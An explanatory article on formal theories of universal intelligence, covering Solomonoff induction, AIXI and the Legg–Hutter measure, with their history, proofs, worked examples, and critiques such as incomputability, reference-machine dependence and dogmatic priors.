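# Formal theories of universal intelligence and their part in practical AI progress

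## What are formal theories of universal intelligence, and what were they expected to do?

Formal theories of universal intelligence mathematically describe a predictor and an agent that would do as well as possible, on average, across every world that a computer program could simulate. There are three main ones. Solomonoff induction predicts what comes next in a stream of data. AIXI is an agent that chooses its actions to collect the most reward in surroundings it knows nothing about beforehand. The universal intelligence measure, which the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed, is a score for comparing any agent with any other. No computer can run any of the three exactly, however much time and memory it has.

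The theories are called "universal" because they assume so little. Most machine learning methods need to restrict the problem, for instance by assuming that the next state of the world depends only on the present one, or that the learner can recover from any mistake. The universal theories assume only that some program could generate the world.

### Programs and complexity

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules. A universal Turing machine can run any program. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, points out that an ordinary computer would count as one if it had infinite memory and never broke down. The theorist first picks one universal machine, called the reference machine, and then measures the length of programs on it.

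The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the object on the reference machine. In an early 2020 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Marcus Hutter*, Hutter described K in more familiar terms as the size of the smallest possible self-extracting archive of a file. A self-extracting archive is a compressed file that recreates the original when someone runs it.

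Legg compares two numbers. The first, $2^{1000}$, is a 1 followed by a thousand zeros in binary. It takes 1,001 digits to write out, but a program to print it needs little more than the instruction "a 1, then a thousand zeros". The second is the result of tossing a fair coin 100 times and writing down the outcomes as bits. This string is about a tenth as long, but it almost certainly has no pattern that would shorten the program, which must therefore contain nearly all of it. There are $2^{100}$ strings of 100 bits and fewer than $2^{90}$ programs shorter than 90 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

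The value of K depends on the choice of reference machine. But any universal machine can simulate any other using a translating program of fixed size, so changing the machine alters K by at most a constant that is the same for every object. This constant hardly matters for long strings, but for short ones it can be larger than the quantity being measured.

K is also incomputable, meaning no program calculates it exactly for every string. Programs can only approximate it from above. Hutter's method runs all possible programs in parallel, gives each a share of the machine's time, and keeps the shortest one that has so far printed the string. The length of that program falls to K after some finite time, but nobody can tell when it has, because a shorter program that is still running might yet print the string. Ruling that out would require knowing which programs ever stop, and Alan Turing proved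 in 1936 that no program can decide this in general.

### Prediction

A Bayesian mixture predicts by taking a weighted average of the predictions from all its hypotheses. It starts with a weight for each hypothesis, multiplies each weight by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, and rescales the weights to add up to one.

Legg gives the example of a coin that is double-headed, double-tailed or fair, with each possibility starting at a weight of one third. Four tosses come up heads, which eliminates the double-tailed coin. A double-headed coin was certain to produce four heads and a fair coin had a 1 in 16 chance, so the weights are now 16/17 for double-headed and 1/17 for fair. The mixture therefore gives the next toss a 33/34 chance of heads.

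Solomonoff induction applies this procedure to an infinite list containing every computable hypothesis. The hypotheses on an infinite list cannot all start with equal weight, so the universal prior halves the starting weight for each extra bit of program length. A hypothesis whose program is ten bits longer than another's starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. Every hypothesis starts with some weight, so only the data can eliminate one.

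Log loss is the usual way to score a predictor of this kind. If the predictor gave probability $p$ to what happened, its loss is $-\log_2 p$ bits. In Legg's example, the loss would be 0.04 bits for a fifth head and 5.1 bits for a tail. The unit is bits because a compressor that uses the predictor's probabilities can store the data in almost exactly as many bits as the total log loss, so better prediction is equivalent to better compression. Language researchers have long ranked their systems by perplexity, which is the same quantity on a different scale. Hutter said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that good perplexity correlates with good performance on the task, imperfectly but well enough to make it a useful target.

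### Action

Unlike a predictor of the weather or the planets, a chess player affects what it predicts, so it needs more than good forecasts of the opponent's moves. The theories describe this case as a loop. At each step, the agent sends an action to its environment, which returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent aims to gather as much reward as it can over its lifetime.

In one of Legg's examples, a player repeatedly guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, keeping both coins if the guess is right and getting nothing if it is wrong. The action is the guess (0, 1 or 2), the observation is how the coins fall, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess 1, which wins half the time. With heavily biased coins, it may be better to guess 0 or 2, and a player who does not know the bias has to learn it during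 play. Legg thinks a huge range of problems fits the same format, from landing an aeroplane to writing an award-winning novel.

AIXI is an agent that starts with a universal prior over environments and plans its actions to maximize expected reward. The universal intelligence measure sums an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. It formalizes Legg's definition of intelligence as the ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which he distilled from dozens of earlier definitions by psychologists and AI researchers.

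### From 1960 to 2024

Ray Solomonoff attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which is usually considered the start of artificial intelligence as a field. According to History of Information's *Solomonoff Begins Algorithmic Information Theory*, he first described the prediction theory in 1960, at a conference at Caltech and in a report that February. He published the full version in two parts in 1964. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) derives prior probabilities from the length of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine produce a given sequence, but offers few rigorous results. Andrei Kolmogorov independently developed the same notion of complexity in Moscow. From about 1970, Leonid Levin, at first with Alexander Zvonkin, reformulated the prior as a weighted mixture of probability distributions, which makes its main properties easier to see.

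For thirty years this remained a theory of prediction. In 2000 Hutter combined it with decision theory, the mathematics of choosing well under uncertainty, to produce AIXI. *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2005) is the book-length treatment. Legg and his doctoral supervisor, Hutter, published the intelligence measure in 2007, and Legg developed it further in his 2008 thesis. Legg then co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, which Hutter later joined. The most recent full account is *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024), an undergraduate textbook that Hutter and colleagues describe as both a prequel to the 2005 book and a sequel covering twenty years of further work.

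### What proponents expected

Hutter believed that AI lacked a definition of its own goal. *Universal Artificial Intelligence* supports this with a thought experiment in which computing power is unlimited. Perfect chess would then be trivial, since a program could follow every line of play to the end, but driving a car would not be, because nobody has defined the problem of driving the way the rules of chess define chess. Hutter proposed AIXI as such a definition for AI as a whole. Anyone who accepts it has only computational problems left to solve.

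In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) argued that the lack of an agreed definition of intelligence had led to circular arguments and slowed the field down. A formal measure would let researchers compare rival approaches and judge overall progress, and Hutter expected it to bring the kind of leap that followed when scientists gave exact meanings to energy, temperature and infinity. In the 2020 interview, he contrasted such a measure with the Turing test, in which a machine passes if a human judge cannot tell it from a person. He did not think the test was as bad as its critics claim, but complained that it gives a designer no guidance on how to build anything.

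The phrase "gold standard" recurs throughout this writing. It appears on the web page for the 2005 book, in the last sentence of the 2012 article, in the 2020 interview and in the abstract of the 2024 textbook. Hutter explains it by analogy with minimax, the rule for perfect play in games such as chess, which is to choose the move that leaves you best off if the opponent always replies as well as possible. No machine can follow that rule to the end of a chess game, but chess programs were developed from it by cutting the search short and estimating the value of the positions reached. AIXI was meant to play the same role for general agents. Hutter acknowledged that the ideal is "completely useless from a practical point of view", but a designer who does not know how to evaluate a system, or how to stop it from fitting noise, can look at how AIXI handles the problem and borrow what is usable.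 The analogy is imperfect because minimax is computable and a programmer can easily see what to trim, whereas AIXI rests on an incomputable prior, and it is much less obvious which parts can be cut without losing what made it ideal.

The boldest expectation was that scaling down the ideal would produce working algorithms. In 2012 Hutter observed that most AI research works bottom-up, extending existing methods to more problems, and suggested that practical intelligent machines might arrive when this work met a top-down effort "in the middle". Joel Veness, Hutter and others had recently built a program that replaced Kolmogorov complexity with a data compressor and exhaustive planning with sampling. It gave some reason for optimism by learning tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a version of Pac-Man without being told the rules. Hutter thought a variant could feasibly learn hundreds of 1980s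 arcade games by trial and error, and that virtual worlds and then selected real-world problems might follow. He also expected the theory to speed up progress towards general AI as a whole.

Others also hoped the theories would have practical uses. Solomonoff wrote in 2009, in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, that the incomputability of the universal prior "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction", and he had a very strong AI system in mind as one application. In 2006 Hutter launched a prize of 50,000 euros for compressing a sample of Wikipedia, reasoning that whoever compresses human knowledge better must have built something smarter. Legg thought the intelligence measure could be used in artificial evolution to select which agents to keep. The process would test agents on trivial problems first, then add harder ones while checking that the agents could still solve the easy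 ones.

But Legg was also the most candid about results. In the abstract of his 2008 thesis, he conceded that attempts to scale the theory down had yielded no practical algorithms "that have been adopted by the mainstream", and that the theory had served mainly as a tool for studying superintelligent machines theoretically. In a later chapter he reviewed the attempts, including a time-limited version of AIXI, a prior that favours fast programs, and a program that rewrites itself once it has proved the change to be an improvement. He found that none came close to the power of the original. He spent a chapter of proofs on whether researchers had merely not yet found the right conversion or whether something more fundamental prevented it. Legg thought a breakthrough might be more likely to come if somebody first discovered a powerful algorithm that predicts many kinds of sequence efficiently,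 and theorists then worked out from it what sort of complexity it can handle.

The theory's definitions, main theorems and a working demonstration were therefore in place before deep learning (the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data) took off in the 2010s. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists major advances since then, including a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks. The paper, whose co-authors include Hutter and Legg, says that modern AI developments are arguably "not mainly driven by Universal AI theory" and that practical algorithms that scale remain elusive.

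Engineers train large language models to minimise log loss over vast amounts of text, and log loss is also the measure by which Solomonoff's predictor is ideal. In the same paper, Genewein and colleagues suggest that one can view this training as an approximation to universal compression with limited resources. Two of the theory's principal architects therefore grant that progress came from elsewhere, but think the resulting systems may be approaching the theory's ideal.

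## How does Solomonoff induction predict, and what is proved about it?

To predict the next symbol of a string, Solomonoff induction takes every program that prints the string so far, weights each one by its length, and compares the total weight of the programs that print a 0 next with the total for those that print a 1. The universal prior thus gives every string x a probability, M(x):

$$M(x)=\sum_{p:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

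Here U is the reference machine, ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits, and x* is any output that begins with x, so a program may keep printing after x. The sum counts only programs that need all their bits to print x. Otherwise, adding unused bits to the end of a program would create more programs that print x and inflate the sum.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, also describe M(x) as the probability that the reference machine's output begins with x when its input is an endless stream of fair coin flips. This is the same quantity because a given program of ℓ bits appears at the start of the stream with probability $2^{-\ell}$.

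A prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities. After the data x, the probability that the next symbol is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1.

### A worked example

Suppose only three hypotheses matter, with invented program lengths. A 5-bit program prints 01 over and over. A 9-bit program prints 0101 and then only zeros. A 3-bit program models a fair coin by copying the rest of its random input to the output. The data are 010101.

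| Hypothesis | Length | Starting weight | Probability of 010101 | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1 | 16/512 |
| 0101, then only zeros | 9 bits | 1/512 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1/64 | 1/512 |

Before any data arrive, the fair coin has 64/81 of the total weight. But it gives each symbol a probability of only 1/2, so its weight halves with each symbol, while the weight of "repeat 01" stays the same. After four symbols, "repeat 01" has 16/21 of the total. The sixth symbol is 1, which rules out "0101, then only zeros". "Repeat 01" now has 16/17 of the total weight and the fair coin has 1/17. The next symbol is 0 with probability 1 under "repeat 01" and 1/2 under the fair coin, so the predicted probability of 0 is 16/17 + 1/34 = 33/34.

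The sum accounts for the fair coin, a random process, even though all its programs are deterministic. The coin enters through a single 9-bit program, the 3-bit copying instruction followed by the six symbols of data, with weight 1/512 as in the table. Rathmanner and Hutter explain that, in general, adding up deterministic programs gives the same result, within a constant factor, as averaging over all computable random processes.

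### The error bound

Suppose the data come from a source μ, meaning a rule that gives every string a probability, and suppose some program can calculate those probabilities. K(μ) is the length of the shortest such program. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, derives the main theorem from one simple property, dominance:

$$M(x)\ \ge\ 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x)\quad\text{for every string }x$$

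M is a sum of nonnegative terms, one of which is μ's probability times μ's starting weight, so M is at least as large as that term, up to a constant factor that depends on the reference machine. In the example, the 5-bit program contributes 1/32 to M for every alternating string, so M is at least 1/32 however long the string is.

Next, take logarithms and change the sign:

$$-\log_2 M(x)\ \le\ -\log_2 \mu(x)+K(\mu)$$

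The left side is M's total log loss on x. The first term on the right is the total log loss of a predictor that knew the source from the beginning. M's loss therefore exceeds that predictor's by at most K(μ) bits over the entire run. In the example, the excess is at most five bits, however long the alternation continues.

The last step turns bits into errors. At each point, take the gap between M's probability and the true one for each possible next symbol, square the gaps and add them. A standard inequality guarantees that this number never exceeds the expected extra log loss at that point, provided the loss is in natural logarithms instead of bits. One bit is ln 2, or about 0.69, in natural units. Summing over all time steps therefore gives

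$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_{a}\big(M(a\mid x_{<t})-\mu(a\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\ \le\ K(\mu)\ln 2+\text{a machine constant}$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the data before time t, a runs over the possible next symbols and E is the average over what the source might produce. Solomonoff published this result in 1978.

An infinite series can have a finite total only if its terms shrink to zero, so M's predictions converge on the true probabilities. For a binary source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total is at most about 693, leaving the constant aside. Every prediction that is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.02 to the total, so the expected number of such predictions is less than 35,000, even over an infinite sequence.

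Most statistical guarantees need much more than a computable source, typically independent observations or a source whose behaviour does not change over time. Even then, Hutter points out, a Bayesian learner with a continuous range of parameters usually has an extra loss that keeps growing with the logarithm of the amount of data, while M's extra loss never exceeds K(μ). *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a bound on the number of wrong predictions. If a predictor that knew the source would make E mistakes, M makes E plus at most a multiple of √E.

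The log loss inequality holds on every string, whether or not μ produced it. M loses at most a fixed number of bits more than any given computable predictor, so if a predictor that people could program does well, M does about as well. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that this guarantee doesn't require assuming that nature is computable.

Under the universal prior, observations can also confirm a general law such as "all ravens are black". The law is a short program, so it starts with a positive weight, and its probability approaches 1 as more black ravens are seen. The traditional prior spreads belief evenly over every possible proportion of black ravens from 0 to 1, so a proportion of exactly 1 starts with probability zero, and no number of black ravens can raise it. Even for a finite population of N ravens, Hutter calculates that after seeing n black ones, the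 probability that all the rest are black is only (n+1)/(N+1). An ornithologist would therefore have to inspect most of the ravens in the world before believing the law.

### What the bound leaves out

The theorem limits the total number of errors without accounting for computing time or showing when the errors will occur. A source may produce a long simple stretch and then switch to something complicated, and the bound allows for this only because such a source has a large K(μ). Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, found this to be an obstacle in classification, where a learner sees a batch of labelled examples and then gets no further feedback. A limit on total errors is of little use there, because the errors may all occur after the training data run out.

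Hutter has a partial remedy. After n observations, his bound on future errors depends on how many bits it takes to describe the source given the data already seen, plus K(n). If a source repeats one picture of a million bits, the original theorem allows about a million errors, while the refined version allows only a handful after the first showing, because "the same picture again" is a very short description.

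Guarantees for the next prediction alone are weak. After n ones in a row, M's probability for a zero is roughly $2^{-K(n)}$, which mostly falls as n grows but jumps up whenever n has a short description. M therefore assigns a higher probability to the sun not rising after 1,000,000 sunrises than after 982,093. Both probabilities are tiny, and the total bound limits how large and how frequent the jumps can be. Rathmanner and Hutter note that in practice nobody knows exactly how many sunrises or ravens there have been, and averaging over that uncertainty smooths out the jumps.

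### Why no program can run it

Leike and Hutter prove that M is incomputable. If a program could calculate M, another program could use it to build a string, at each step choosing a symbol to which M gives a probability of one half or less. After t symbols, M's probability for the string would be at most $2^{-t}$, which shrinks towards zero. But because a program produced the string, dominance implies that M's probability for it can never fall below some fixed positive number. This is a contradiction, so no program can calculate M.

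The argument uses hardly anything specific to M. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had published a more complicated version in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, a programme to find formal rules for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Putnam required a universal learning method to eventually pick up every computable pattern and to be computable itself. No method can meet both conditions, because for any computable predictor one can build a computable sequence on which the predictor never gives the actual next symbol a probability above one half.

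Laplace's rule, for example, predicts a 1 with probability (ones so far + 1)/(symbols so far + 2). At the start the probability is 1/2, so the adversary may choose 1. The rule now gives 2/3 to another 1, so the adversary chooses 0. The probability returns to 1/2, the adversary chooses 1 again, and so on. This produces the simple alternating sequence 101010…, yet the rule never gives the next symbol a probability above 1/2. A better predictor would detect this pattern, but the same procedure would produce another sequence that defeats it.

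The problem is worse when the hypotheses are sentences in a scientific language instead of patterns in a string. Putnam also wanted a language rich enough for science, which must at least include arithmetic. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) examines a 1982 framework by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir that gives every true statement of arithmetic probability 1. No formula of arithmetic can define these probabilities, because "has probability 1" would then define arithmetical truth, and Alfred Tarski proved that arithmetic contains no such definition. This is a much stronger limitation than incomputability. The paper rebuilds the framework on what mathematicians can prove instead of what is true. Arithmetic can define the new probabilities, but no program can compute them.

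### Levin's repair and its price

A universal predictor would naturally mix all computable sources, but no program can list them all, because one could use a complete list to construct a computable source missing from it. Leonid Levin avoided this problem by enlarging the class to include sources whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below, with estimates that rise towards the true value. He also let the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to less than one, because a program may print a few symbols and then print nothing more. A program can list this larger class, and the class contains its own universal mixture.

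M can now be approximated from below. To do this, one can run all programs in parallel and add $2^{-\ell(p)}$ to a running total each time a program p finishes printing x. The total never falls, and it converges to M(x). Putnam's adversary no longer works because it cannot be sure that a probability is below one half when the current estimate may later rise above it.

A prediction is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), and the estimates of both parts keep rising, so the estimate of the ratio can rise or fall. Leike and Hutter proved that no program can approximate M's predictions from below. Sterkenburg has a simpler proof by contradiction. If some program could, an adversary could print 1s until the program's estimated probability of another 1 passed one half, which must happen eventually because an endless run of 1s is a computable pattern that M learns. The adversary would then print a 0, go back to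 printing 1s, and repeat this forever. The resulting sequence would be computable but M would never learn it, which contradicts the fact that M learns every computable sequence.

Solomonoff induction is still computable in the limit, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right prediction, but nobody can tell when it has settled. Sterkenburg argues that anyone using such a predictor must at some point stop waiting for better guesses and issue a forecast. If a program decides when to stop, the combined procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program could make that decision, the method could never have been carried out.

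The probabilities in Solomonoff's predictions can add up to less than one, because some programs stop printing. Solomonoff rescaled them to add up to one, which leaves them computable in the limit. Removing every program that stops printing is a more thorough fix, but Leike and Hutter showed that for some reference machines the result is not computable even in the limit. Sterkenburg accepts that Levin's version still learns every computable pattern, as Putnam's first condition requires, but it fails the second condition because no program can compute its predictions, so it is not a universal method that anyone could follow. If computability is given up, the mixture of all computable sources also learns these patterns, and its probabilities do add up to one.

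### Changing the reference machine

All these results depend on a reference machine that somebody has to choose. Since any universal machine can simulate any other, the choice alters K by no more than a constant. Formally, this is the invariance theorem: for any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

$$|K_U(x)-K_V(x)|\le c$$

A similar result holds for M. The two machines' probabilities for a string differ by at most a fixed factor, so changing the machine adds at most a fixed amount to the error bound.

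How reassuring this is depends on whether the machines or the string is chosen first. If two machines are fixed and the string then grows, the difference in complexity per symbol shrinks toward zero. But if the string comes first, Sterkenburg notes, a later choice of machines can make the difference as large as you like. In the worked example, suppose a machine has a 1-bit command for "010101, then only ones". That hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/2, and after 010101 the predictor gives 1 a probability of 94%, whereas before it gave 0 a probability of 97%. If the next symbol is 0, the hypothesis is ruled out and the old weights return, so the mistake adds a one-time loss of about four bits. A predictor can recover from that, but an agent that acts on a bad prediction may do itself lasting harm.

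Rathmanner and Hutter accept that predictions from short strings can be arbitrary, and that nobody has found an agreed definition of a "natural" machine. They suggest putting all existing scientific knowledge before the new data, so that the string is never short. This helps, but they slightly overstate the case when they claim that predictions from long strings become independent of the machine. If the data come from a computable source, predictions from different machines converge on the truth and therefore on each other, but Sterkenburg points out that on some other sequences they never agree.

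### Does the theory justify Occam's razor?

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer simpler explanations. Supporters of Solomonoff induction often present the theory as a proof that this advice is sound, and Rathmanner and Hutter give an attractive argument for this. The argument starts with no preference among programs, for example by treating all 512 strings of nine bits as equally likely programs. Sixteen of them begin with the 5-bit program for "repeat 01" and behave exactly like it, since the last four bits make no difference. Only one is the 9-bit program for "0101, then only zeros". The shorter program therefore gets sixteen times the weight, even though the starting assumption did not favour simplicity. Rathmanner and Hutter call this "a fundamental justification for Occam's razor".

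Sterkenburg disagrees, as he did in his doctoral thesis, *Universal prediction* (Sterkenburg, 2018). His main objection is that the proof does not rely on simplicity. M learns every computable pattern because of dominance, which requires only that each hypothesis starts with some positive weight. The link with short programs is also not a property of the predictors themselves, because one can define exactly the same family of universal predictors by feeding the machine bits from a biased coin, or from many other random processes, and then a program's length no longer determines its weight. The word "simple" is a problem too. Every predictor corresponds to some code that gives short descriptions to the strings it assigns high probability, so every predictor has a bias towards simplicity by the standard of its own code. Recommending one code over the others requires a further argument, which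 the theorem does not supply.

Hutter's 2007 paper shows that replacing the universal prior with any other computable set of weights cannot increase any source's weight by more than a constant factor. So no computable prior can favour complex hypotheses across the board, and none has an error bound that is better by more than a constant. Some preference for short programs is therefore unavoidable. But this also makes such a preference poor advice, since a statistician who has never thought about simplicity already has it, and the constant is large enough to hide any particular preference.

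The defenders also respond to the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that if all possible problems are equally likely, every learning algorithm does equally badly on average. With two labels, each algorithm gets half of the unseen cases wrong, because the training examples carry no information about them. Lattimore and Hutter reject the assumption that all problems are equally likely, because it would make a sky that has been blue for a thousand years just as likely to be green as blue tomorrow. They use the universal prior instead and prove that some algorithm then has an expected error below one half, provided the training set is large enough and covers all but a fixed number of cases. The gain comes from the simplest problem, in which every label is 1. This problem keeps a fixed share of the prior however many cases there are, so an algorithm that predicts 1 after seeing only 1s does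 better than chance on average.

Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak", and they doubt that even the best algorithm would do well under the universal prior without good training data. But it shows that "no free lunch" does not rule out general learning in a world with structure. Rathmanner and Hutter think that every scientist already assumes the world has structure, and that denying it is absurd.

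They are probably right about scientists, but this concedes most of Sterkenburg's point. The proof that simple hypotheses predict well assumes a world in which they tend to, so it cannot justify that assumption. Sterkenburg also accepts that computable structure is a very general assumption, but he objects that it gives no guidance about learning methods that actually run on computers. By Putnam's argument, each of those methods fails on some computable patterns, and Sterkenburg advises its designer to find out which kinds of data its bias suits.

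## How does AIXI choose actions, and in what sense is it optimal?

AIXI considers every program that could be generating its observations and rewards, works out how each would respond to every possible course of action, and takes the action with the highest average reward. Shorter programs count for more in the average, as they do in Solomonoff induction, to which AIXI adds the search over actions.

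### The equation

At step t the agent sends an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which is an observation together with a reward $r_t$. If the agent's life ends at step m, Hutter's rule for the next action is

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{p:\,U(p,\,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here "arg max" means the action that gives the largest value, U is the reference machine, and p is a program of ℓ(p) bits. $a_{1:m}$ and $e_{1:m}$ are all the actions and percepts from the first step to the last. A program takes the actions as input and must print each percept before it reads the next action, so a percept can't depend on later actions.

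The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum applies the universal prior to environments by adding up the weights of all programs that would output these percepts in response to these actions. The first t−1 actions and percepts have already happened, so the sum excludes any program that would have output different percepts.

The rest of the formula multiplies the total reward of each possible future by the weight of the programs that would produce it, then works backwards from the last step, m. For every situation the agent could be in at that step, it finds the action with the highest weighted reward. It then does the same for the step before, assuming the agent will make the best choice at the last step, and so on back to the present. A chess program searches in a similar way, but it looks for the opponent's best reply, while AIXI averages over percepts.

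With two possible actions and two possible percepts at each step, the search alone covers more than a trillion ($4^{20}$) possible futures over 20 steps.

Many papers replace the fixed last step with discounting, which multiplies a reward k steps ahead by $\gamma^k$ for some γ below one. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one, and a reward 1,000 steps away for almost nothing.

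### Two levers

An agent that knows nothing about its surroundings must sometimes give up reward to learn. Suppose only two possible worlds are consistent with the history. In both, lever A always gives a reward of 0.5. Lever B always gives 1 in the first world, which has a weight of 1/5, and always gives 0 in the second, which has a weight of 4/5.

The first pull of B is worth only 0.2 on average, against 0.5 for A. But it also tells the agent which world it is in. If B pays, the agent keeps pulling it and collects m over m steps. If B doesn't pay, the agent has wasted one step and collects 0.5(m−1) from A. Trying B first is therefore worth

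$$\tfrac15\,m+\tfrac45\cdot 0.5\,(m-1)=0.6m-0.4$$

| Steps left (m) | Always pull A | Try B first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 59.6 |

AIXI tries B if it has more than four steps left. It needs no separate rule telling it to explore. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI explores only when it expects the information to be useful, unlike agents that receive a bonus for anything new, and that it stops when it is sufficiently certain.

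The same calculation shows that whether AIXI tries B depends heavily on the prior. If the world in which B yields reward has weight w, AIXI tries B only when it has more than (1−w)/w steps left. A weight of 1/5 requires more than four steps, and a weight of 1/1001 requires more than a thousand. Each extra bit of program length halves a world's weight, which roughly doubles the number of remaining steps needed to make trying B worthwhile.

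With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the agent tries B only if w is above 1/101. Below that it pulls A forever, even if B would give twice the reward, because pulling A gives the same result in both worlds and so never changes the weights.

### What AIXI's optimality means

The main guarantee is that no agent gets more expected reward than AIXI, averaged over all computable environments with the same prior. Genewein and colleagues call this the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal, and note that other agents may do better in particular environments. The guarantee follows almost immediately from the definition, because AIXI's equation selects the action that maximises this average. How much the guarantee matters depends on whether anyone should care about that average.

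No agent can do best in every environment. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. In one world, the left door leads to the maximum reward forever and the right door leads to zero forever, while in another world the doors are swapped. Whichever door the agent chooses first, it gets zero reward forever in one of the two worlds. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), therefore examines weaker standards of optimality that an agent might meet.

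Hutter had proved in 2002 that AIXI meets one of these, Pareto optimality, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. He also proved that AIXI learns to predict the consequences of its own behaviour, in the sense that the reward it expects from continuing as it is converges to the reward it will actually get. There is no such guarantee for actions it doesn't take, so an agent that only pulls lever A can stay wrong about lever B even when its predictions about A are correct.

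### Priors that prevent learning

Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a badly chosen prior can make AIXI follow almost any policy. They take a computable policy, such as "always do nothing", and construct a world that behaves exactly like AIXI's ordinary mixture of environments as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. They give this world a weight of 1/2 and scale the ordinary mixture down to a weight of ε/2, where ε is small. The result is a legitimate universal prior because every computable environment still has positive weight.

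Suppose ε = 0.01 and rewards are scaled so that the best possible future is worth 1. While the agent follows the policy, the new world and the ordinary mixture predict the same percepts, so no observation can shift weight between them, and the new world keeps about 99% of it. Departing from the policy is therefore worth at most about 0.0099, and AIXI won't depart as long as the ordinary mixture gives the policy an expected value above 0.01. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior because the threat of punishment makes the agent conform to an arbitrary doctrine.

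The same change would do little harm to a predictor. The ordinary mixture still has a weight of 1/200, so a predictor using the dogmatic version loses at most $\log_2 200$, or about 7.6 bits, however long it runs. The agent can lose nearly all the available reward because it observes only what follows the action it took, whereas a predictor observes what comes next whatever it predicted. This is why the invariance theorem, which makes the choice of reference machine tolerable in prediction, has no counterpart for AIXI.

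A dogmatic prior can make AIXI fail even at very simple tasks. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, the prior can hold AIXI to a policy that gets only every third bit right. That policy averages 1/3, while random guessing would average 1/2. In a task with several levers, the agent can get stuck on any lever that gives some reward. Leike and Hutter found that an agent that cares only about the next reward escapes the problem in the prediction task, because predicted future losses don't affect its choices.

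Their second construction uses a reference machine that scrambles the agent's actions before the environment receives them. Each program begins with m extra bits, which the machine uses to flip some of the agent's first m actions. For every program that flips a given action, an equally long one leaves it unchanged, so on average the agent's choices don't affect what happens in the first m steps. If the agent lives for m steps, every policy is therefore optimal. The machine is unnatural because all its programs are longer than m bits, and the construction fails if the agent lives longer than m steps.

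Excluding such machines as unnatural requires a definition of a natural machine, which is still missing. Leike and Hutter point out that requiring short translations to and from a trusted machine leaves open which machine to trust. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, and proved that the calculation has no stable solution.

Leike and Hutter also proved that every policy is Pareto optimal, so this property does not distinguish AIXI from other policies. If a challenger does better than a given policy in some environment, there must be a first situation in which the two act differently. Another environment can lead both to that situation, then give a reward of 1 forever to an agent that acts as the given policy does and 0 forever to any other. A short program can specify this environment, so it belongs to the class of computable environments,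 and the challenger does worse in it. Therefore, no policy can do at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of reference machine. This is considerably weaker than the original claim, though they still allow that AIXI may serve as a gold standard.

### Why AIXI stops exploring

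A dogmatic prior has to be chosen deliberately to make AIXI fail, but AIXI can also fail with an ordinary prior. It is reasonable to require a learning agent to be asymptotically optimal, which means that the gap between the future reward it will get and the most that any agent could get from the same position shrinks to zero over time. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI doesn't achieve this in every computable environment.

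A variation on the lever example shows how this can happen. Lever A still gives a reward of 0.5. For every number k, there is a world in which lever B gives nothing until step k and a reward of 1 from then on, and there is also a world in which B never gives a reward. AIXI may test B several times, and each failed test rules out the worlds in which B would already be giving rewards. The total weight of these worlds is finite, so the share belonging to worlds in which B starts later shrinks towards zero. Once that share is below 1/101, an agent with γ = 0.99 never pulls B again, so it never finds out if B later starts giving rewards.

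Leike and Hutter trace the problem to discounting. An agent that values early rewards more has to start exploiting what it knows before it knows much, so it relies on its prior and never collects the evidence that would correct that prior. However, in worlds where the next state depends only on the current state and action, and where the agent can always get back to any state, a Bayesian agent does become optimal if it looks further and further ahead as it ages.

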